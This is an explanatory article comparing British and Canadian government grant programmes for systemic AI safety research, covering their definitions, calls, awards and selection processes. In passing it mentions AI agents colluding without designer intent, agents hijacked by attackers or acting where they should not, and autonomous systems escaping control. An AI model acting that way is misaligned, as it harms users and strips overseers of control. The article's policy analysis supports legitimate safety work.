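# Government grants for systemic AI safety research in the United Kingdom and Canada

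## The two institutes and their grant programmes

Systemic AI safety is research on protecting societies and key infrastructure from the risks of using artificial intelligence (AI). The British and Canadian governments both fund this research, or something close to it, through grants to universities, companies and other bodies outside government. The British funder is the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI systems for the government and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The Canadian funder is the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a newer body that delegates its outside research to CIFAR, a charity in Toronto. By the spring of 2026, each programme had backed 20 projects. The largest British awards were £200,000 and the largest Canadian ones C$700,000.

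### What an AI safety institute does

A government AI safety institute is a public research body that studies what the most capable AI systems can do and how they might cause harm, so that ministers do not have to rely on companies' claims. The British institute came first. The prime minister announced it on 26 October 2023, according to *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), the technology secretary's letter to a House of Lords committee. It launched on 2 November, the closing day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the launch turned the Frontier AI Taskforce, which had spent four months building a testing team, into a permanent body that would test new models before and after their release.

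The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave the institute three functions: testing advanced systems, doing and supporting basic safety research, and passing information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Under the same paper, the institute is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe and takes no responsibility for a company's decision to release one. The Canadian institute has no regulatory power either, and Research Money described its role as funding research and informing policy. Neither institute can compel anyone, so their findings matter only if ministers, regulators or companies act on them.

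Both institutes concentrate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The British government acknowledged in its founding paper that the term is contested, and it also included narrow systems, built for a single task, that could do serious harm. It defined AI safety as the understanding, prevention and mitigation of harms from AI, whether physical, psychological, social or economic, which is broad enough to cover nearly everything the grants later funded.

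Much of the British institute's early work was on model safety, which means making a model itself less harmful, for instance by testing it for dangerous abilities or retraining it. Sociotechnical research studies a technology together with the people, organisations and rules around it. If a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, a model safety researcher might measure how often the model invents a symptom, while a sociotechnical researcher might study whether tired doctors stop reading the original notes and who is responsible for a missed allergy.

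The case for employing testers in government rests on access. Tests that bear on national security need sensitive knowledge that only governments hold, and ministers complained in 2023 that nobody outside the leading companies could verify the tests those companies ran on their own models. But most people who understand hospitals, courts and power grids work elsewhere. In *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024), the UK government's guidance for applicants, officials acknowledged that the institute had so far looked at how models could be misused or go wrong, while the risks also depend on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate. They wanted the grants to build a community of researchers on the subject, and they promised to meet grant holders regularly and introduce them to people inside and outside government who could use the results.

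In the UK AI Security Institute's example of cyber-attacks, its own testers measure how far a model can support an attack. Systemic safety researchers study how vulnerable critical infrastructure is to that attack and how to make it less vulnerable, including by using frontier AI in defence.

### The British grants

Donelan announced the grants, worth up to £8.5m, at the next AI summit, in Seoul, on 22 May 2024. The UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding set to break new grounds* gave one example of a fundable idea, which was to curb fake images by acting on the platforms that spread them instead of the models that generate them. Shahar Avin, an AI safety researcher on secondment to the institute, and Christopher Summerfield, one of its research directors, were to lead the programme. The government's named partners were UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the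 umbrella body for Britain's public research funders, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

Applicants then waited almost five months for a call, while a general election brought in a Labour government. The new ministers kept the scheme and, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*, added detail on its aims and timetable. The call opened on 15 October 2024 and closed on 26 November. According to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*, the first phase was worth £4m, enough for about 20 projects at up to £200,000 each, and the rest of the £8.5m was to follow in later phases. Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, presented the grants as a way to win public trust so that AI could spread faster through the economy and public services. The Canadian government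 made much the same argument a month later.

These were seed grants, which are small, short awards that let a team try out an idea before anyone commits larger sums. The University of Cambridge's notice of the call, *AI Safety Institute*, lists 12 months of funding, computing resources where a project needed them, and "more substantial awards" in later rounds. A team that has to recruit a researcher, get access to a hospital or a council and run a study within a year may only just have results when the money stops, so the promise of later rounds was a large part of the design.

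Two established public funders, both part of UKRI, ran the competition. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) mainly funds university research, and Innovate UK funds research and development in companies. They suited a call open to both academics and businesses, and the UK AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024), a list of questions and answers, labels which answers concern each group. EPSRC and Innovate UK already had systems for judging several hundred applications, which the institute, a young testing body, did not. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*, the two funders led the evaluation and the institute made the final choice. The Alan Turing Institute, a partner in May, was not among the partners that the government named in October.

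On 14 February 2025, after bidding had closed but before the winners were made public, Kyle renamed the institute the UK AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he tied the new name to risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government added that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. These statements are hard to reconcile with the 2023 founding paper, in which ministers listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the things the institute would test for. The grants went ahead, and the institute announced the 20 winners under its new name by 25 April 2025.

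The institute has since changed departments as well. It was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026, when the prime minister broke up the department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*.

Grants were always a minor part of the British institute's work, and the £8.5m for them was small compared with its overall funding. The government had put an initial £100m into the taskforce that preceded the institute, and had promised to repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money.

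### The Canadian institute and CIFAR

Canada gave outside research the larger share. The federal government promised C$50m for an institute in its 2024 budget, according to the *Question Period Note* (2024) from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry ministry. The note is a briefing that helps a minister answer questions in parliament. By that May the British government had announced a partnership with the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which did not formally launch until 12 November. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), the C$50m covers five years and the institute is part of ISED. A dedicated office there oversees the research agenda and deals with foreign partners, but most of the research happens elsewhere.

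That research runs in two streams. In the first, the National Research Council of Canada, the government's own research organisation, carries out projects that ministers want done, for example on cybersecurity or with safety institutes abroad. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025) counted 13 of these, including work on detecting deepfakes, on safe robots and on the risks of AI agents (systems that act with some independence). Only the second stream is a grant programme. Researchers propose the questions, and CIFAR chooses among the proposals and passes on the money.

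CIFAR received C$27m for the programme, a little over half of the institute's initial budget. The agreement runs from 8 November 2024, four days before the public launch, to 31 March 2029. In the official record of the contribution, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada said it expected new knowledge and skills, collaboration between universities, companies and public bodies, resources on AI safety for policy makers, and trained people who stay in the field. None of these has a numerical target, so CIFAR has a lot of freedom, but the programme will be hard to evaluate.

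CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a charity that brings together scholars from different fields and countries to work on long-running questions. It reported having 15 research programmes and nearly 400 researchers in 20 countries (CIFAR, 2024). CIFAR got the safety work because it has been the federal government's partner in the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy, the world's first national AI strategy, since 2017. The government has put about C$742m into the strategy, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note*. The strategy produced three national AI institutes that gather university researchers and work with industry: Mila in Montréal, the Vector Institute in Toronto, and Amii, the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, in Edmonton.

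Many Canadian grant holders have the title "Canada CIFAR AI Chair". The chairs are awards that help the institutes and universities pay for professors and their laboratories, to attract researchers to Canada and keep them there. There were 143 chair holders in May 2026, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors*.

The safety programme relies on this network throughout. The researchers Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot direct it, and a research council advises them. Research Money reported that the council's nine other members came from the three national institutes, the National Research Council and the University of British Columbia. Brooks (2024) explained in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute* that the international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI guided the programme's first priorities. Yoshua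 Bengio, the founder of Mila, leads that report, and the British institute hosts its secretariat.

Canada could start with little delay because it built on people already in place. As a result, the same few institutes supply both the advisers and many of the grant holders. Three of the four Canadian researchers who won money for AI alignment work in February 2026 were Canada CIFAR AI Chairs at Vector or Amii (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*).

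### Calls and awards, 2024 to 2026

CIFAR makes two kinds of award of its own. Catalyst Projects are small awards for new research ideas, and Solution Networks give a multidisciplinary team two years to build a tool and put it into use. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) named the first ten Catalyst Projects in June 2025. Each was worth C$100,000, according to *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (The Canadian Press, 2025). The first two Solution Networks followed in November and received C$700,000 each, according to *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety* (University of Waterloo, 2025).

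CIFAR changed the rules for the second Catalyst round, inviting only applications led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities (CIFAR, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety*, 2025). Davidson (2026) announced the eight winners in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*.

The four alignment awards of February 2026 belong to the Alignment Project, an international fund that the UK AI Security Institute leads for research on making AI systems behave as intended. This research is closer to model safety than to systemic safety, and the four awards are not among the 40 projects.

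| Date | Country | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | UK | Government announces £8.5m for systemic AI safety grants | UK government |
| 15 October 2024 | UK | First call opens, worth £4m; it closes on 26 November | UK government |
| 12 November 2024 | Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute launches, with C$27m for CIFAR | Brooks |
| February to April 2025 | UK | UK AI Security Institute names 20 seed grants | UK AI Security Institute |
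| 4 June 2025 | Canada | CIFAR names ten Catalyst Projects | Brooks |
| October 2025 | Canada | CIFAR opens the second Catalyst call | CIFAR |
| November 2025 | Canada | CIFAR names two Solution Networks | University of Waterloo |
| 19 February 2026 | UK and Canada | Four Canadian projects join the Alignment Project | Brooks |
| 28 March 2026 | Canada | CIFAR names eight more Catalyst Projects | Davidson |

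Britain spent its first £4m in a single round, while Canada has awarded smaller amounts over time. The awards in the table, together with the C$1m for alignment, total roughly C$4.4m. That is about a sixth of what CIFAR is due to receive, though nearly a third of the agreement's term had passed by the end of March 2026. Some of the difference will have gone towards running the programme, and larger awards may still come. In its national strategy of June 2026, the federal government set aside C$50m for the Canadian AI Safety Institute (Swensrude, 2026, *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy*).

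## What each programme counted as AI safety

The British and Canadian funders both said they were funding AI safety research, but their calls covered different work. The British institute divided the field into two parts and funded only one. CIFAR started from a broad definition and narrowed each call separately, first by topic and later by the project leader's academic discipline.

### The British definition

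In its questions and answers for applicants, the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, defined systemic AI safety in terms of societies and their key infrastructure, and included both present and future risks. It distinguished this from model safety but wanted work on both, and it presented the grants as an addition to its own model evaluations.

*Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, the UK AI Security Institute article that launched the call, defines the field slightly differently, as covering the broader societal risks of deploying AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". The two definitions overlap almost entirely, but this one describes what researchers should leave alone, while the other describes what they should protect. For example, retraining a power company's AI system so that attackers find it harder to fool would protect infrastructure, but it might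 fall outside this definition because it is also work on a model.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses misinformation to illustrate what was in scope. A project on how to build people's trust in legitimate digital content while AI output remains unreliable was in scope, but a project on better ways to fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) so that its answers are more factual was not.

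There is a sensible case for drawing the line there, although the institute explained it only as a way of working on several fronts at once. A more factual model helps only the people who use it, and anyone who wants to spread false stories can pick a different one. A reliable way to check that a video came from a particular broadcaster works whichever model made the fakes. A university team with £200,000 is also unlikely to be able to change a leading company's model, but it can run a study with readers or newsrooms. However, some problems are easiest to fix in the model. For example, a model that invents less would help a doctor who reads AI summaries, which can include invented allergies.

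Within its scope, the UK institute accepted projects that studied how societal systems are vulnerable to frontier AI, gathered the data needed to decide how to respond, or proposed and tested an intervention. A project could therefore succeed without building anything, which was not true of every Canadian call.

The institute also wanted work on the next two to five years, roughly the end of 2026 to the end of 2029 counting from October 2024. It expected more of the economy to adopt AI in that period, models to act on behalf of users and adapt to their tastes and beliefs, synthetic audio and video to improve, and AI models to interact with one another more often. It was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to develop, so a study of machines far more intelligent than people would have been a poor fit.

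### Themes and sectors

The institute suggested five themes that cut across the economy. The first was monitoring, meaning tools that track where AI is used and which parts of society it is likely to affect. Applicants might ask how people who spot a risk can alert people who can act on it, for example through incident reports. They might also borrow methods such as simulations and stress tests from climate science, epidemiology and finance.

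Markets for AI risk were the second theme. If an insurer could estimate how likely an AI system was to fail, it could charge careless firms more, giving firms a financial reason to take care. The institute asked how insurers could price both continuing harms to particular communities and rare catastrophes. Catastrophes are harder to price because insurers usually rely on past losses, and there are few from AI catastrophes.

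The third theme was infrastructure for AI agents, such as identifiers that show which agent is acting, logs of its actions and real-time monitoring. The institute wanted to know which agent-related threats developers cannot address before release. It identified risks in interactions between a person and an agent, between an agent and the world, and between two agents, and in whole populations of agents, where patterns might emerge that studying a single agent would not reveal.

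The fourth area was governance tools, the technical systems and institutions that public bodies would need to watch for risks across sectors and respond to them. The institute's examples included algorithms that act as circuit breakers, and privacy-preserving technology that would let an authority monitor risk without collecting people's data.

The last theme was over- and under-reliance on AI. Over-reliance is systemic when many users or infrastructure companies act on wrong outputs, or have no plan for when the AI becomes unavailable. The institute asked how much reliance is acceptable, given how critical the task is and how easily an organisation could replace the model.

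The institute's one fully worked problem statement was about reliance on chatbots that give legal and medical information. It argued that existing benchmarks measure what models know about medicine or law, but that there is little data on how people use the answers. Public bodies and industry associations had no figures on use, no agreed measures of appropriate reliance, and no scenarios for what might happen to the two professions. For this problem, the institute wanted evidence about patients, lawyers and doctors.

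The AI Security Institute then listed ten sectors, with concerns and possible projects for each. The table shortens them.

| Sector | Concern | Example of work in scope |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy and media | AI could manipulate opinion or weaken trust in institutions, though evidence of current impact is limited | Measuring trust in democratic processes and finding ways to raise it |
| Education | Worse learning and disrupted assessment | A system for gathering evidence on frontier AI in education |
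| Economy and labour market | AI that replaces workers' tasks instead of complementing them | Ways to make workers at every income level more valuable |
| Health, biosafety and biosecurity | Unclear responsibility in healthcare; biological advances that help attackers | Mapping who owns the risk; AI tools that screen orders for synthetic genetic material |
| Finance and insurance | Collusion, insider trading and coordinated failures, possibly without human intent | Simulating failures and monitoring markets in real time |
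| Law | Users who misunderstand unreliable tools; fake evidence | Training for lawyers and judges; tools for assessing suspect evidence |
| Emergency services | Misallocated resources, reinforced bias and failures during a crisis | Data governance, training and incentives that catch failures early |
| Transport | Simultaneous failures; bias that affects planning and access to services | Assessing how AI adds to the risk of simultaneous failure |
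| Food, water and energy | More centralised production and control, which makes failures worse | Monitoring and reducing those risks |
| Communications and information technology | AI that finds and exploits weaknesses in infrastructure | Automated threat detection that favours defenders |

Applicants could propose other subjects. Several of the institute's suggestions are highly technical, and some involve building new AI tools. Eligibility therefore depended little on whether a project was technical or social. A team could write any amount of software, provided it did not try to make AI safer by changing the model that posed the risk.

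### Two older traditions

The institute said that systemic safety draws on sociotechnical research, citing *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* by Laura Weidinger and colleagues (2023). The paper divides evaluation into three layers: what a system can do, what happens when a person uses it, and what happens to society when its use spreads. For misinformation, a researcher would ask whether the model produces convincing falsehoods, whether readers believe them, and whether people end up trusting genuine news less. A model can do badly on the capability test but cause little harm because nobody believes it. The British grants funded research on the human and societal layers, while the institute's staff continued to work on capabilities.

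The other tradition is system safety, a branch of engineering that developed around dangerous technology such as aircraft and power plants. Its practitioners treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the operators, managers and rules, so an accident can happen even when every component works as designed. Roel Dobbe applied this to AI in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the institute's second citation. He argued that choices about the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe, and that hazard analysis must include the setting in which people use it. For example, a program may rank emergency calls correctly on most days, but people may die if its data feed fails after operators have stopped questioning its rankings.

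Dobbe's argument supports studying more than the model, but it doesn't justify leaving the model out. A system safety engineer would treat the model as one component among many and change it if that were the best way to remove a hazard. The institute's exclusion was a division of labour that makes sense only as long as somebody else does the excluded work. The institute itself uses system safety methods on models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published after the renaming, its researchers adapt hazard analysis from the nuclear and aviation industries to map how autonomous AI systems might escape control.

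### Awards close to the boundary

Several of the 20 winning projects look like technical work on AI systems, judging by the titles the UK AI Security Institute published. C3Infer, at Imperial College London, is a framework for confidential and certified inference, the stage when a trained model produces answers. It meets the institute's test fairly easily because it protects the computing around a model and the data that passes through it.

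The University of Edinburgh's project on agents in competitive and cooperative games is a less clear case of systemic safety. The institute wanted to know how collusion might emerge among agents without any designer intending it, and had asked for tests of this in its call. But the project's title also mentions improving the agents' behaviour, which might mean altering the models. An Oxford project covers the evaluation and certification of agents that operate computers, although the institute had classed the evaluation of harmful capabilities as model safety. The case for funding it is that it studies what happens when an agent can freely use an operating system, which is a question about deployment.

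Another Oxford award, "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model", is the hardest to classify as systemic safety. The institute described the work as "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory" that would lead AI systems to make safer and more aligned choices. On this description, it belongs with model safety because it aims to change how the AI itself decides. The titles and summaries are short, and a project may look different once under way, but the institute seems to have treated the boundary between systemic and model safety as a strong preference rather than a strict rule.

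Agents blur the boundary between the model and society. That boundary is fairly clear with a chatbot, which writes text that a person decides how to use. An agent books the ticket or moves the money itself, so its behaviour is part of what happens in the wider system, and changing one changes the other. The institute's stated interests raised this difficulty from the start. My Research Connect's *First Call of Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants to Open Soon*, an early notice of the scheme, lists among them the harmful side effects of AI systems that act autonomously on digital platforms, and uses the word "mitigating" for one kind of project.

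### Bias and the new name

Bias was a minor topic in the British call, and none of its five themes was about discrimination. The scope list mentions bias under emergency services, where the institute feared that AI might reinforce societal biases, and under transport, where it asked about systemic biases that affect urban planning and access to services.

The UK government dropped bias from the institute's focus when it renamed the institute in February 2025. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted two critics of the change. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, said it risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and the UK, and warned that the public could turn against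 the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued that if the government stopped examining the data used to train AI models, the most powerful internet platforms would decide what goes into them instead.

Ten days after the renaming, the technology secretary replied indirectly in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports sociotechnical solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's work on AI assurance, which is meant to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly. In a written statement the same day, he said the institute's staff had "always focussed on" security (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

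Birtwistle had said it was unclear whether any plan to address bias remained. The letter names one, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, but Kyle did not say whether it would examine the most capable models, which the institute can test and most researchers cannot. His claim of continuity also conflicts with the remit that ministers set out in 2023.

Neither Kyle nor the two critics mentioned the systemic safety grants. Their argument was about the institute's remit, so it applies to the grants only by implication. None of the 20 winning titles mentions bias, but the call had barely invited such work, and applicants had written their proposals before the renaming. It is therefore impossible to tell from the list of winners whether the new name influenced the final choice.

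The AI Security Institute's later research agenda listed six areas of risk: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Societal resilience covers the risks of deploying frontier AI widely across the economy and society, which had been the subject of the grants. According to the institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, the societal resilience team started with four priorities: critical overreliance on AI, emotional dependence on it, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. The team chose serious harms that current or near-term AI makes possible and that it thought it could track and reduce.

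Overreliance and finance carried over from the 2024 call as priorities, and emotional dependence became one. Information, jobs, education, healthcare and justice moved to a list of subjects the team would like to monitor. Bias appears on neither list. The boundary between models and systems also disappeared. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes the first grant fund created under the new name as paying both to harden critical industries and to ensure oversight and control of highly capable AI.

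### The Canadian definition

CIFAR made no comparable division. It describes the programme as fundamental and applied research on "the technical and social-impact challenges of AI Safety", covering both short-term and long-term risks of frontier systems. In its October 2025 call, CIFAR called AI safety a broad field that "includes both technical and sociotechnical dimensions". For the risks, it referred applicants to the social, political, ethical, legal and economic implications set out in the International AI Safety Report of January 2025.

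Yoshua Bengio's report had guided the programme from the start. Hemmadi (2025), in *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech’s risks*, described it as a 298-page document with input from 96 researchers and government officials. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems with many uses. Its concerns include models that help people find security flaws or develop diseases, and agents that do things they should not or that attackers hijack. It also covers older complaints about discrimination, privacy, artists' rights and lost jobs.

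The British government commissioned this report, and Kyle also cited it in his letter to support the view that danger may come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. CIFAR adopted the report's full range of risks, including discrimination, which the British institute had just set aside. The report gave CIFAR little help in choosing among these risks, however, because it found that experts disagree about AI's downsides and made no specific recommendations.

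CIFAR's directors made the first choices about the programme's scope themselves. At a webinar in February 2025, they said it would begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation, breaches of privacy, and bias and discrimination (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). Research on whether a far more intelligent AI might threaten humanity's survival would have to wait. The directors also ruled out research on AI's environmental effects, such as its energy use, to keep the programme's resources on safety.

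The environmental exclusion departs from the programme's own source, the International AI Safety Report, which has a section on risks to the environment. It is also open to dispute. In an article that Lowey quoted about that month's AI summit in Paris, the policy researcher Lisa Soder grouped "societal and environmental dangers" as things a summit should address. CIFAR's practical reason for the exclusion is fair given its C$27m budget, but a budget limit does not show that environmental harm falls outside safety.

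### Four calls, four scopes

The first Catalyst call opened at the end of January 2025. According to Hemmadi, it invited year-long projects on issues such as identifying AI-generated content, using machine-made data to train language models, and protecting privacy in fields such as health care. In Lowey's article, Nicolas Papernot, one of the directors, explained the interest in machine-made data. He said that developers will increasingly train models on text and images that other models produced, and that nobody understands the consequences. He said the new models might become unstable when attacked, or might never learn how varied the real world is.

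These are largely questions about models, and most of the ten winners proposed technical work. Brooks described one project, by Gauthier Gidel, that automates the search for weaknesses in language models so that developers can evaluate and train them better. Mijung Park's project removes troublesome data from image generators to stop them producing explicit content or reproducing private information. Both are model safety in the British sense, so the institute would have had to reject them under its rules. Some of the others would have fit the British programme, including a study of how software engineers keep control of AI tools that write code.

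CIFAR then issued its call for Solution Networks, which it dates to 4 March 2025. The directors had said beforehand that these larger awards might fund work on problems such as how developers, users and regulators share information about flaws in AI systems. The call instead covered the safety risks of synthetic content and AI safety in the Global South, according to *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, a Memorial University notice for its own researchers.

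The notice also has the firmest exclusions in the Canadian programme. CIFAR would not consider proposals that focused solely on technical solutions, such as better machine learning algorithms, or proposals whose main goal was to advance a field of study. Every network had to develop defined prototypes, practices or tools. This excluded teams that only improved a model, much as the British call did. It also excluded teams that only investigated how, say, hospitals rely on AI, which the British institute would fund.

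Only social scientists and humanities scholars could lead projects in the second Catalyst round, in October 2025. CIFAR offered to help them find computer science partners and listed four areas of interest.

The governance, institutions and public engagement area included the international arrangements needed to oversee frontier AI, and ways for the public to influence them. In the risk, uncertainty and societal foresight area, CIFAR asked about AI's effects on well-being, relationships and work, and about lessons from nuclear power, aviation and financial regulation. The ethics and value alignment area covered what it means to align AI with human values in different cultures. The synthetic content area included fraud, political manipulation and provenance (information about where content came from).

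When CIFAR turned to humanities scholars, it still asked how to collect training data that makes models safer, and it hoped the scholars would help design benchmarks, training strategies and even the architecture of AI systems. In the British programme, such a proposal would have been out of scope, whatever the applicant's discipline. CIFAR also asked how to define safety and risk from the perspective of society, and encouraged scholars to engage critically with the concept and history of safety, so applicants could win funding to study what the term means.

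| Call | Main subjects | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UK seed grants, October 2024 | Risks to societal systems and infrastructure over two to five years | No work on changing the AI model itself |
| Canada, first Catalyst call, January 2025 | AI-generated content, machine-made training data, privacy | No research on environmental effects |
| Canada, Solution Networks, March 2025 | Synthetic content; AI safety in the Global South | No purely technical projects and none aimed mainly at new knowledge |
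| Canada, second Catalyst call, October 2025 | Governance, societal foresight, values, synthetic content | Lead researcher from the social sciences or humanities |

### Where the two definitions disagree

The British approach was more predictable. Applicants could read the misinformation example and guess, usually correctly, whether an idea qualified. It is hard to name a harmful use of AI that CIFAR's definition leaves out, so its applicants had to wait for each call to learn what CIFAR wanted to fund. But CIFAR never had to explain why a project on agents or decision theory was "systemic", and it could fund a team that worked on both a model and its users.

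Some of the difference is probably because the British institute employs its own model testers and CIFAR does not. The institute could reserve its grants for what its testers did not cover, and it later funded outside alignment research separately, through the Alignment Project. CIFAR funds researchers elsewhere, so a programme that left out models would have left out most of what Canada's AI institutes are known for.

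The two Solution Networks illustrate the disagreement. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes one on dialect bias involving Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak, mostly in West Africa. CIFAR and Canada's International Development Research Centre fund the network. Language models trained on standard English often mistake Pidgin for toxic or offensive speech, so social media platforms may censor its speakers and automated services may treat them unfairly. The team plans to create the first bias and safety benchmarks for Pidgin and an open-source toolkit for auditing models and reducing the bias, with a network of citizens in Nigeria helping to evaluate the data.

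CIFAR announced this award nine months after the British government said its institute would not focus on bias. In Britain the project would have faced two objections, because it is about bias and because part of the remedy may lie in the models. But it also describes a failure in society's systems, in which a flaw that a developer in California may never notice determines who can speak online in Lagos. This is very close to the harm to particular communities that, under the British call, insurers would price.

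The other network is building a free tool to help courts spot evidence that AI may have fabricated. This work would have fitted easily within the British programme, because the British institute's 2024 list of fundable ideas included better tools for assessing such evidence.

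## How projects were chosen and who received the money

More than 300 teams applied for the British grants, and 20 received one. The UK AI Security Institute published enough about the process for outsiders to follow each stage. CIFAR was more open about how it scored proposals in its second Catalyst round, but it did not give the number of applicants when it announced its winners, so readers can calculate a success rate only for Britain.

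### From 300 British applications to 20 grants

Anyone eligible could lead one application and co-lead one other, and universities and companies could submit any number. Applicants needed only an approximate budget in the first stage. The UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, asked for detailed costs only from teams that reached the second stage, so more than 200 others did not have to prepare them.

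EPSRC and Innovate UK ran the reviews. More than 150 reviewers from outside the institute and UKRI read the applications and shortlisted 82. The institute had promised applicants an answer by mid-December, about three weeks after the call closed. If two people read each application, each reviewer had about four to judge in that time.

The 82 teams then had until 9 January 2025 to send in full budgets, details of their partners and any other information EPSRC needed for its checks. An expert panel assessed their proposals for merit and potential impact. Its chair was Siân John, the chief technology officer of the cybersecurity company NCC Group and an EPSRC member. The institute then chose which projects to fund.

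| Stage | Entered | Went through | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| External review | Over 300 | 82 | At most 27% |
| Panel and final choice | 82 | 20 | 24% |
| Whole competition | Over 300 | 20 | At most 6.7%, or one in 15 |

The two stages were about equally hard to pass. The institute did not say how many of the 82 proposals in the second stage the panel recommended. It had told applicants that it would follow both the panel's recommendations and the programme's objectives, so the winners may not be the panel's top 20. A funder that wants to cover hospitals, courts and power stations has good reason to pass over a fourth strong proposal on the same subject, and the institute described the winners as a diverse portfolio. But outsiders cannot tell how much of the result was the panel's judgment and how much was the institute's preference.

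The institute also told applicants that it might use partial randomisation when drawing up the shortlist. In this method, reviewers accept the clearly strong applications and reject the clearly weak ones, and the funder draws lots among the rest. Supporters argue that reviewers agree fairly well about the best and worst proposals but not about those in the middle, where success may depend on who reads the application. A draw is also quick. But a good proposal can lose to a worse one by chance, and the losing team learns nothing about how to improve.

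There is no evidence that the institute held a draw. When it announced the winners, it said that reviewers had shortlisted the 82 applications and did not mention random selection. It could still have held one, since reviewers could have scored every proposal and left the last few places to a draw. The institute had also reserved the right to change the process if demand was high.

According to the UK government, the institute was due to confirm the winners by the end of January 2025 and award the first grants in February. The institute published the list after changing its name, so the list was at least two weeks and possibly almost three months late.

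### What British winners agreed to

The grants were worth up to £200,000 (roughly C$370,000 at spring 2025 exchange rates) for 12 months. The project lead had to work for a British organisation, either one that UKRI already funds or a non-university organisation that could lawfully receive a government subsidy. People without an employer could not apply.

Researchers abroad could join as co-leads, but foreign partners could receive no more than 30% of a grant, or £60,000 of a full award. UKRI paid the British organisation, which passed on the partners' share and was responsible for checking the partners. A foreign co-lead could not take over if the British lead left. Only two of the 20 winning teams included organisations abroad. McGill University and Mila, both in Montréal, joined a project at Oxford, and Queensland University of Technology in Australia joined one at Southampton.

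Grant holders own what they create, but they must make every reasonable effort to share their findings publicly and must release any software under an open-source licence, which lets anyone use and change it. This is a small burden for a university team, but a company may have to give away code it could have sold, which might have put some businesses off applying.

Reporting requirements were heavy for grants of this size. Every team had to submit quarterly progress updates, meet officials regularly, attend the institute's workshops, present unfinished work to the other grant holders and write a final report. Officials could suspend payments if the updates were late or poor. Teams also had to notify them at once if spending differed from the agreed plan by more than 5% (£10,000 on a full award).

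The hardest condition was probably the ban on extensions. Teams could get one only in exceptional circumstances under equality law, and they had to cover any overspending themselves. If a university took three months to hire a researcher, the project lost a quarter of its time.

### Three Canadian competitions

CIFAR gave applicants for its first Catalyst round about four weeks, compared with six in Britain. According to Lowey, proposals were due by 27 February 2025, and projects would typically receive C$100,000 for up to a year. In June, Brooks listed ten winners, each with C$100,000 for one year and support for up to two postdoctoral researchers (recent PhDs on temporary research contracts). Splitting the grant between two of them would give each C$50,000 and leave nothing for computing or travel. The money therefore suited professors who already had a laboratory and other grants.

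Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada says the Catalyst grants are for "high-risk, high-reward initiatives". Many of the first winners, including Yoshua Bengio, were well established, but the grants may still have funded their riskier ideas.

The competition for Solution Networks opened on 4 March 2025 and closed on 15 April, according to CIFAR. Teams first submitted an expression of interest, a short outline that comes before a full proposal. According to a notice from Memorial University, a network could have two co-directors and up to four other members, at least one of whom had to work at Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute. Teams working on synthetic content had to have most of their members in Canada and include both a technical expert and someone from the social sciences, humanities or law. Teams working on the Global South needed a member in Canada and another in the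 place where people would use the tool, and CIFAR preferred teams with members from at least two countries in the Global South. The university's notice gives a deadline of April 2026, a year after CIFAR's date, so it may describe a repeat of the call on the same terms.

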